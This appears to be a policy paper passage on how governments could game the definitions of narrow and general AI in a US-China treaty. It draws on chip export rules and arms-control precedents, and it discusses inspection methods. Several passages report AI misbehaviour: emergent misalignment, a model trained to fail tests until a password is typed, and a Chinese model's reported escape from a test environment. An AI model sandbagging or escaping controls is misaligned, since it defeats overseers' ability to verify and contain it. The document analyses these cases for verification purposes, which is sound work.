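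In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, rewrote the rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some unrestricted chips could train AI models almost as well as restricted ones. The bureau dropped the transfer rate as a test, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. It kept the performance threshold, now called total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. It also clarified how to calculate TPP, because companies had complained that the old rule allowed several methods.

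The new rule also limits performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The table shows how the rule treats data-centre chips bound for China.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Seller must notify the government, which may require a licence |
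| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Seller must notify the government, which may require a licence |

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so slowing its chip-to-chip links no longer made it legal to sell. But designers could still build chips that stayed just under the added thresholds. A chip with a TPP of 2,390 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a performance density of 2.99, which keeps it out of every controlled category.

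In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around an export-control threshold to enable Chinese AI, she would "control it the very next day". *'We cannot let China get these chips'* (Martin, 2023) reports that Nvidia had by then designed three more chips for China in response to the new rule.

The Nvidia case is strong evidence of how designers respond to a numerical limit, but Nvidia is a company that wanted sales rather than military power. The US government could also rewrite its own rule within about a year, whereas the parties to a treaty would have to agree on a new limit, and a state that benefited from the old one could refuse.

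### Dividing one capability among several models

Missile designers could gain little by dividing a capability, because two missiles that each fly 3,000 kilometres cannot together hit a target 6,000 kilometres away. Computing is easier to divide, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added its density limit to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining many smaller ones.

A state might do something similar with AI models. Suppose it trains ten models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each. Every run is below a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but together they use 9 × 10^24, nine times the limit. Each model could have 30 billion parameters and train on 5 trillion tokens. A single model trained with all of that compute could have 100 billion parameters and train on 15 trillion tokens.

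If all ten models learn from the same data, the state mostly gets ten similar small models. It does better if each model specialises in a different field and a program sends every question to the right one. Even then, each model has to learn ordinary language and basic facts for itself. Suppose these basics take 6 × 10^23 FLOP per model, leaving 3 × 10^23 for its special field. Learning the ten fields and one set of basics then takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and the remaining 5.4 × 10^24 is spent learning the same basics nine more times.

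How well the ten models could replace the large one depends on the job.

| Job | Could ten smaller models match one large model? |
|---|---|
| Answer separate questions about law, chemistry and engineering | Often, if each model specialises in a different field |
| Write a program that has to pass a set of tests | Sometimes, because the tests show which attempt works |
| Plan a factory where legal, chemical and engineering choices affect one another | Probably not, unless one of the models understands all three |
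| Solve a problem that is beyond every one of the ten | Usually not |

Repeated attempts help only when a model has some chance of succeeding. If ten models each have an independent 2 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer.

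Under Scher's draft, the authorities of a coalition led by the United States and China would have to approve and monitor each of the ten runs, so a state that applied for approval would reveal all ten. The parties would dispute whether the authorities may refuse a run because of the other nine, even if it is within the limit by itself. They would also have to decide whether ten models sold as one product are one system or ten.

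American regulators faced a similar question about data centres. After 2023, companies based in China could not legally buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close this gap. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

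Two data centres with 700 H100s each would both be below the limit, but the rule adds them together if they are linked. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes digitally linked sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. The clause shows that the drafters expected companies to divide their computing, though not that anybody had done so to stay below this new limit.

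The rule also started a dispute about whether the bureau's 2023 rule had already prohibited these rentals. The bureau now says that it had. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it thought it lacked that power. A company that followed the published advice could now be accused of a violation.

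### Labelling by mission

The Soviets called the Backfire a medium-range bomber because of the missions they had built it for. A government could likewise describe a general model by the job it does and claim the exemption for narrow AI.

An accurate label could still cover a model with a wide range of abilities. A coastguard might register its model as a "maritime safety assistant", although the model has to forecast storms, explain shipping law, translate distress calls, diagnose engine faults and advise a sailor with chest pains. The coastguard would argue that the model is narrow because of its purpose, while a rival would argue that it is general because of its abilities. They would have the same dispute over the air force's Campaign Planner.

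The chip rules already include exemptions based on purpose. The 2023 rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. The classification therefore depends partly on how the seller chooses to market the chip. The November 2026 rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Online shops use these systems to suggest products. If a shop's system also includes a language model that discusses products with customers, officials will have to decide whether it is still a recommender.

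These exemptions show why a label can be valuable, though they are not evidence of abuse. When a numerical limit restricts something harmless, drafters tend to exempt it based on its purpose. Anyone close to the limit then gains by claiming that purpose.

### Keeping conversion potential

A state can design a permitted system so that it can be quickly converted into a restricted one. Japan did this in the 1930s with its four Mogami-class cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 separated heavy cruisers from light ones by the calibre of their guns. Japan gave each Mogami fifteen 155-millimetre guns, which made it a light cruiser, but designed the ships so that the navy could replace these with 203-millimetre guns. Japan later left the treaty system, and from 1939 it rearmed all four as heavy cruisers.

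The guns complied with the treaty for as long as Japan belonged to it. Making them replaceable was gaming, because Japan kept to the calibre limit while preparing to exceed it. Japan also declared the ships' weight as 8,500 tons when the true design weight was 9,500, which was ordinary cheating.

A state could do the same with either an AI model or the computers that train it. It might give a permitted coding model far more capacity than coding needs and keep legal, medical and scientific texts ready for further training. Or it might build a data centre with 10,000 H100s to train weather models. Scher and colleagues' estimate for 16 H100s implies that this data centre could perform 10^25 FLOP, the scale of GPT-4's training, in about eleven days. Unlike the Mogamis, which the navy had to rebuild substantially, the data centre would need no new hardware.

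Conversion potential is hard to classify because nearly every large computer has some. A state that buys 10,000 chips for weather forecasting may want only better forecasts. Extra capacity can also be innocent, since developers often do not know in advance how large a model a task needs.

Some limits on a design are easier to remove than others. Nvidia said that customers could not program the A800 chip to exceed the permitted transfer rate. But if a language model is limited to fishing only by an instruction, an administrator can delete that instruction.

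The November 2026 chip rule deals with conversion by covering changes in how chips are used. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can require a new licence, even if they are not moved, when the operator starts using them to serve restricted companies.

### Calling a changed model the old one

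Moscow said that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, and a government could similarly describe a heavily changed AI model as a version of an old one. Scher's draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models, which would give a model's owner a reason to make that claim. If the limit applied separately to each round of training, ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would add 9 × 10^23 FLOP in total, with every round under the limit.

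Missiles could be compared by measurements such as throw-weight. Further training can make an AI model much more capable, usually without changing its number of parameters or the storage it takes up. SALT II's 5 per cent rule, if applied to a model's size, would therefore usually miss such a change. Developers can also make a model far more useful without changing it, by giving it a web browser and a program to carry out its instructions. The treaty would have to say whether that counted as a new system.

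The owner might add that it had trained the model further on only one subject. But research suggests that the effects of such training can spread well beyond that subject. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven. Signals inside the model before the narrow training helped predict which answers would get worse, so the result depended partly on the starting model.

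*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the spread to a small set of internal patterns that already existed in the original model and that four unrelated subjects shared. Suppressing these patterns during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model with no narrow training raised the rate to as high as 45.4 per cent.

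When an earlier experiment presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. An inspector who knew only that a developer had trained a model on insecure code could not have predicted whether the model would become broadly misaligned.

These experiments undermine the argument that further training on only one subject must leave a model unchanged in other respects. They do not show that narrow training makes a narrow model general, because they measured behaviour rather than ability. A model that gives malicious advice after training on bad code, for example, has not learned any chemistry from that code.

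### Limiting what is tested

If a treaty classifies systems by their test results, owners have a reason to choose tests that produce the classification they want. Russia flew the RS-26 far enough once for it to count as an intercontinental missile, then flew it over much shorter distances. The owner of an AI model, by contrast, would usually want tests that showed only a few of the model's abilities, so that it looked narrow.

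Suppose a developer tests a military planning model on 500 planning problems and reports that it performs well. Nobody has tested it on medicine or software, so the report contains no evidence that it is general, and the developer could argue that it has demonstrated only one ability. The developer might also report how the model performs alone, although officers will use it with a search engine and several other programs. Even if every result were accurate, a rival would still disagree about what the results proved.

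An AI developer also loses less than a missile designer by limiting official tests. A general will not trust a missile to fly 6,000 kilometres if it has never flown more than 2,000, and a rival may detect any long test flight. An AI developer can learn everything it needs to know about a model by testing it privately in its own building, so the official record may leave out much of what the developer knows.

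However, an inspector with access to the model can ask it about the subjects that the official tests left out. The Americans could not test-fire an RS-26 themselves. Leaving subjects out of the official tests will achieve little if a treaty gives inspectors that access, but it is an easy way to game the exemption if the treaty relies on reports from the owner.

### Objections

The cases in this argument are a biased sample. Historians write about the Backfire and the SS-25 because governments fought over them, and few people write about a definition that worked. The United States and the Soviet Union kept most of SALT II's limits until Reagan abandoned them, and the Americans found no Soviet silo that broke the earlier limit on enlarging silos. The chip cases have the same bias, because a company that stops selling a restricted chip attracts less attention than one that redesigns it. According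 to Tom's Hardware, AMD, an Nvidia competitor, said in September 2022, the month before the chip rule came out, that it could no longer sell its MI250 in China but believed its MI100 was unaffected.

The objection is right that the famous cases can show only that a move is possible and how it works, not how often states game definitions. Estimating that would require listing every definition in a set of treaties and counting the disputed ones. But one gamed definition can matter more than twenty undisputed ones if it determines how states classify their most important weapon, and the line between narrow and general AI would be central to a treaty that exempted narrow AI.

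Another objection is that the Backfire may not have been a case of gaming, since Tupolev did not design it to evade the treaty. That weakens the prediction that states will design systems to exploit the line between narrow and general AI, but it strengthens the prediction that they will argue about where the line falls, because the Backfire was disputed for five years anyway. Companies already build coding models for ordinary commercial reasons, so an AI treaty would face borderline cases from the start that nobody had designed to evade it.

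A government that expects gaming may also see it where there is none. The United States suspected for about four years that Soviet launch-control posts might be illegal missile silos. AI could make this problem worse because there could be more cases to judge. Suppose states carry out 100 permitted training runs in a year and game the rules in five. Inspectors have a fairly good test, which flags 80 per cent of the gamed runs but also 10 per cent of the honest ones. They would make 13 or 14 accusations, and nine or ten of them, about 70 per cent, would be wrong.

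Those figures are invented, but whenever most states comply, most accusations can be false. A falsely accused government may conclude that it gains nothing by complying, and politicians who dislike the treaty can use the accusation to argue against it.

### Ranking the six predictions

The ranking below reflects how strong the precedents are and how well each move would carry over to AI, not how much harm it would do.

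| Rank | Move | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designing just under a number | Nvidia's A800, H800 and later chips | A company did it, under one government's rule |
| 2 | Keeping conversion potential | The Mogami class | Ordinary computers also have this potential |
| 3 | Labelling by mission | The Backfire and the purpose exemptions in the chip rules | The label may be honest |
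| 4 | Calling a changed model the old one | The SS-25 | The two governments never settled the case |
| 5 | Limiting what is tested | The RS-26 | Inspectors with access could run their own tests |
| 6 | Dividing one capability among several models | The chip rules' limits on density and linked data centres | Several small models may not equal a large one |

Designing a product to stay under a numerical limit comes first because Nvidia did it repeatedly and said so. Conversion potential ranks above labelling because the designers of the Mogami cruisers planned to change the guns, whereas the Soviets may have believed what they said about the Backfire. The SS-25 is a close precedent for renaming a changed model, but the charge against the Soviets depended on disputed estimates of throw-weight.

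Dividing a capability among linked models ranks last because no arms control case closely resembles it and the technical gain is uncertain. It would rank higher if researchers showed that ten linked models, each trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, could match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP on work that draws on several fields at once.

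## Drafting devices and whether they carry over to AI

To counter some of the ways states game definitions, arms control negotiators counted whole types of weapon, demanded visible changes, wrote down numbers for disputed aircraft and argued about the rest in a private commission. An AI treaty could use a version of each device, but the negotiators designed them for large metal objects that governments owned, whereas an AI model is a computer file that usually belongs to a company.

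### How a model differs from a bomber

Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), warn that treating AI and nuclear technology as similarly disruptive can lead people to overlook how differently the two work, and that picturing the United States and China as Cold War rivals can lead them to overlook everybody else.

Analysts could measure the Backfire in a photograph, but an AI model has no outward sign of what it can do. Of two files of the same size, one might contain a model that forecasts the weather and the other a model that is competent at chemistry.

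The Soviet Union needed about two decades to build 500 Backfires, whereas a one-gigabit connection can transfer a language model with 70 billion parameters in 19 minutes. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and experts quoted in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* worry that people can alter and share these models with little oversight. Someone may not even need a model's file to copy it. According to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

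Models also change after their owners start using them. An engineer can retrain one or connect it to new tools overnight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If Zhipu succeeds, it will be hard to tell when one version ends and another begins.

Finally, the Soviet state owned Tupolev, which built the Backfire, whereas the American government does not own OpenAI. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* contrasts China's central oversight of AI companies with the United States' greater reliance on voluntary commitments. China can already require companies to register algorithms and undergo security assessments. The United States would probably need new laws before it could promise a rival how its AI companies would behave.

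### Counting a whole type

Under SALT II, one flight test with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) made every missile of that type count as MIRVed, so neither side had to look inside the other's silos. An AI treaty could classify a model as general once any copy had passed an agreed set of tests, then count everything its owner built from the same base model as general too. Under this rule, the air force's Campaign Planner would count as general because its base model does.

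This rule fits AI models better than missiles in one respect. Two SS-18s could carry different numbers of warheads, but two exact copies of an AI model have the same abilities if their owners give them the same tools.

Deciding which models belong to the type is hard. If a laboratory shrinks a general model into a small translator that can no longer write software, a treaty that classifies models by ancestry still counts the translator as general. That gives the laboratory less reason to remove the other abilities. Distillation creates the opposite problem, because the new model can acquire many of the old one's abilities without containing any of its parameters.

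A restricted ability would cause more trouble if testers found it a year after a company published the model, because thousands of people might already have copies. The SALT parties could locate each other's launchers by satellite, but nobody has a complete list of the people who have downloaded a model and passed it on.

### A difference that removes the capability

SALT II would have exempted a bomber variant with fuel tanks fixed in its bomb bay, but not one with only a painted stripe.

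Instructing a language model to discuss only fishing is like painting a stripe on a bomber, because it leaves the model's other abilities in place. Training it to refuse other subjects is only a little better. The closest equivalent to a blocked bomb bay is a model that never had the ability, such as one trained only on weather readings. Photographs could not confirm this, so inspectors would have to examine the model's training data and test it.

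The device works better on hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way of wiring data centres so that they can run models but cannot easily join a large training run. Engineers would put 128 chips in a group with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry answers to users' questions, which are short, but not the far larger amount of data that chips must exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code.

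The size of the group matters, though. If 16 H100s take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, 128 take about three months. The slow link would stop a thousand groups from training a frontier model together, but a single group could still reach the ban threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under a limit that low, inspectors would need smaller groups or some way to see what each group was doing.

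### A number for the disputed system

The Americans never got the Backfire classified as a heavy bomber, but they did get a production limit that they could check by counting.

If the United States and China could not agree on whether coding models were general, they could leave the question open and agree on numerical limits. These could cap computing capacity ("no more than the equivalent of 20,000 H100s for coding models") or large training runs ("no more than six a year above 10^23 FLOP"). A cap on copies would be useless, since an owner can make another in minutes.

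Satellites could count Backfires because they were all built at one factory in Kazan. Coding models come from many companies, so each government would have to divide its six training runs among competitors and catch any company that carried out a seventh. The limit would also go out of date faster than a limit on bombers. A developer may need only a third as much compute to train an equally capable model a year later, and Backfires did not improve that quickly, so the promise would need an expiry date.

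### A fixed baseline for modified models

SALT II compared each modified missile with the types that had flown by May 1979, so states could not get around the limit through a series of 5 per cent increases. Drafters of AI rules have to choose both a baseline and a measure of change, and two existing texts make these choices differently.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Scher and colleagues instead use an absolute cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect.

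| Compute used for the original model | EU guideline: new model above | Scher's draft: banned above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 | 10^23 |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP (about DeepSeek-V3) | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 10^23 |

The two thresholds coincide for an original model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. For larger models, the EU allows much bigger changes. A company could add 9 × 10^24 FLOP to the largest model in the table, three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 from scratch, without creating a new model under the guideline.

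A proportional threshold makes sense for the EU's purpose, which is to decide which company is responsible for a model. A company that crosses it takes on legal duties but may still go ahead. An absolute cap would suit a treaty meant to stop models from becoming more dangerous better, because a given amount of training does not become harmless when the original model is large.

Both rules would miss light additional training like ChatBIT's and any improvement from better tools. To catch those changes, the parties would have to keep the test results from the day of signing and repeat the same tests on later versions, with the tools connected.

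### Presuming the worst about undeclared activity

Under START I, each side had to list its missiles and where it based them. A missile at an unlisted base was a breach, whatever its owner intended. Scher's draft similarly presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

The device could also cover hardware. A government could accuse somebody of hiding a cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100s by showing only that the chips existed and that nobody had declared them.

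A developer might respond by scattering the chips. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or are "networked to perform workloads together". The last test is meant to cover chips in different cities with slow links. But an accuser who relies on it must show that the chips were working together, which again requires evidence of what they were doing.

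Honest mistakes would also be common. Three standard servers with eight H100s each exceed the limit, and a university department might own them without having heard of the treaty. The parties would need a grace period for late declarations, like the one the Soviets in effect received for their overdue launchers in 1976.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with substances that mostly have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink but can be converted into mustard gas in one step. Banning only mustard gas would have let states stockpile the ingredients, while banning thiodiglycol itself would have ended its use in ink.

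The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. Every toxic chemical and every precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Even then, the "types and quantities" must be consistent with that purpose. If an ink factory uses two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year but stores 200 tonnes, the quantity is inconsistent with making ink, whatever the managers say they intended.

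The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, but these mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit, and do not limit what counts as a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on the lists, but it was still a chemical weapon under the Convention. The parties added Novichoks to the lists the following year.

An AI version would restrict every large model unless its developer intended it for a permitted narrow purpose and its data, compute and tools remained consistent with that purpose. A weather service's model trained on 40 years of temperature readings would be exempt. It would lose the exemption if the service also trained it on three trillion words of law, medicine and computer code, even if the service only intended to forecast rain. This rule would deal with labelling by mission much better than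 an exemption based on purpose alone.

A limit based on purpose depends on knowing what the purpose requires. Chemists can calculate how much thiodiglycol goes into a litre of ink. Nobody can calculate how much compute weather forecasting requires, because developers keep finding that larger models do better. The limit is even harder to apply to military planning, since almost any knowledge is consistent with it. A model also remains available after its permitted use, whereas thiodiglycol is used up in making ink.

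Scher and colleagues mention a weaker purpose-based rule, the international ban on blinding lasers. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and they point out that it would not stop somebody from making such a weapon by accident. That wording would work poorly for AI, because a model can also have abilities that its developers did not intend.

### What inspectors could check

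All these devices depend on facts that a rival can establish. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart reviewed possible methods for establishing such facts, assuming that any cheater would be a government with plenty of money and skill.

Chips are the easiest to verify. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The time a chip takes to answer signals from servers around the world could also show roughly where it is. If a server receives the answer within ten milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server, because no signal travels faster than light. But anybody who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer from elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres, since only a few companies can make the chips.

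It is harder to show that known chips are not training a large model. One method is to account for their time. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner can show that 700,000 were used to answer users' questions, the remaining 20,000 could have performed at most about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. That rules out a training run above the draft's ban threshold that month, but not a smaller one that needed approval.

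Inspectors would also have to know that the owner's records were honest. They could repeat a sample of the recorded work in another data centre, but both governments would have to trust that their secrets would not leak from it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Power consumption gives some clue to what chips are doing, though a determined government could probably disguise it.

Testing a finished model raises other problems. The inspectors need to know that they have the model its owner uses, and the owner needs to know that they will not steal it. A trusted execution environment may help with both. This is a sealed part of a computer that runs only programs both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a state's best engineers. They also thought the science of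 testing was too immature to establish many of the properties that governments would care about. Testers may also lose control of the model. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the controls of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute.

The least technical methods may be among the best. Scher and Thiergart thought interviews and whistleblower protection were likely to work, and governments could start on both immediately, while most of the technical methods still needed years of development.

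### Opening a military model to a rival

Suppose the Chinese navy wants to train a planning model with 20 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens. The run would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the ceiling in Scher's draft. It would be legal, but China would have to open the code and training data to inspectors representing both China and the United States.

The navy would have good reasons to refuse. Its exercise records might show where it expects to land troops. Intercepted messages in the data would reveal which American codes the Chinese had broken, and sonar recordings would show which submarines China could hear. If the inspectors obtained a copy of the partly trained model, American engineers could test it on thousands of invented situations and learn which ones it got wrong. An American commander would object to Chinese inspectors for the same reasons. Scher and colleagues list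 leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

Mistrust makes refusal more likely. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China has made no proposal like Anthropic's to put independent monitors inside AI companies.

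The disclosure rule might also push the navy towards general AI, because training a new narrow model would reveal naval secrets to inspectors. The navy could instead train an existing general model further on its records, using less than 10^22 FLOP. Scher's draft would require no approval for that, so no inspector would see the records.

New START's inspectors faced a smaller version of this problem. They had to count the warheads on a missile without learning their design, so the treaty let the host cover the warheads. Scher and Thiergart's methods suggest how a host might similarly hide an AI model's sensitive details during an inspection.

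| What the navy discloses | What it could show | What stays secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip time | The run stayed under the limit | Data, code and model | It shows nothing about breadth |
| A sample of the work, repeated in a trusted data centre | The records are honest | Most of the data and code | Both sides must trust the building |
| Sealed tests on civilian subjects | Whether the model knows law, medicine or programming | The model and its military skill | The model may hide abilities |
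| Access for an AI system that both sides trust | Answers to agreed questions about the data | Everything else | Both sides must first trust such a system |

The sealed tests look most useful for exempting narrow AI. To show that its planner was narrow, the navy would only have to show that the model was bad at everything else. The Americans would see only its scores in chemistry, contract law and so on, not how well it planned.

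The navy could cheat by training the model to fail those subjects until somebody typed a password. To detect this, inspectors would want to train the model a little more inside the sealed environment. If its chemistry went from hopeless to excellent after a few hundred examples, the ability was probably there already. A planner good enough to be worth hiding might fail the inspection even if the navy didn't cheat, because planning requires so much general knowledge.

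### A standing commission

The Standing Consultative Commission let American and Soviet officials privately ask each other about puzzling facts. An AI commission would need engineers as well as diplomats, and a way to inspect a model without publishing the findings.

The closest equivalent is the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and must then agree on which ones to share. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a university's network, read some files and left would meet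 Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

Tsinghua University and Brookings have done some of the groundwork on terms. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, they have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology. The reports can show officials how the other side uses a word, but they don't commit either government to a meaning.

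Slow agreement on definitions would be a greater problem for AI than it was under SALT. In the dispute over Soviet air-defence radars, the two sides took about five years to agree on a definition. If the compute needed for a given AI ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 in that time. Scher's draft allows emergency changes, but they lapse after thirty days if Washington or Beijing objects.

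### Liu Chong's case against a fixed line

Liu Chong runs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In an article of September 28, 2026, he argued that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese account based on the South China Morning Post's report, says he wants the two governments to track how the risks change and match their response to the level of risk.

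They would first agree on what degree of autonomy makes a model dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Liu would not require either country to share model parameters or core technology, though he wants American companies to publish more about the risks of their closed models.

His approach would avoid a flaw of compute limits, which can restrict a very large weather model more tightly than a coding model that has started to automate AI research. Officials could also step up their response without first renegotiating a treaty if a new training method made small models dangerous.

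But graded responses need lines too. Four levels of risk have three boundaries between them, and each government would want its own models on the lower side. Chinese and American officials might well disagree about whether Kimi K3's escape from the British test environment was a curiosity, a security incident or a reason to stop training, and they might swap positions if the model were American. In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is AI's greatest risk?"), the Tsinghua researcher Dong (2025) argues that countries and companies already compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them, and considers this a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology. That may be right for research, but competing definitions are a problem when an official has to decide within days whether a laboratory must shut down a training run.

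Liu's colleague Li Yan, who heads another institute at the same think tank, is more open to fixed lines. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li calls for clear red lines around high-risk behaviour. *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, also by Li, adds that military uses must be limited and that a multilateral framework could limit the intensity of the competition. These lines would restrict what states and systems do, not how general a model may be, so Li and Liu do not necessarily disagree.

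A crisp threshold is useful because it leaves less to judge. A developer and an inspector can do the same calculation before a training run starts. If the Soviets had promised to build Backfires at a "low-risk" rate, American analysts would have had no number to check production against.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should have to happen before governments relax a limit on AI training. He argues that a condition everybody can recognise is usually a poorer measure of the danger, and that companies with money at stake will work to satisfy its wording whatever its purpose. He ranks accuracy above ease of verification and recommends a fixed period of restriction, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Putting accuracy first is reasonable for deciding when to lift a ban, because the restriction stays in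 place while the experts argue, but riskier for deciding what the ban covers, because developers can keep training in the meantime.

Negotiators could meet part of Liu's objection by writing scheduled reductions into the rule. The ceiling could start at 10^24 FLOP and fall to a third of its previous level each year unless both governments agreed otherwise. It would reach about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, and every developer would know the figure in advance. The schedule would be wrong if progress sped up or slowed down, but a government that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade its rival, whereas under Scher's draft it need only veto a tighter one.

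Liu's levels could then apply below the ceiling, where a mistake would probably do less harm. Neither government has yet accepted a ceiling. World Journal reports that when Bessent described the new dialogue in November, he made no commitment to limit the technology's development.
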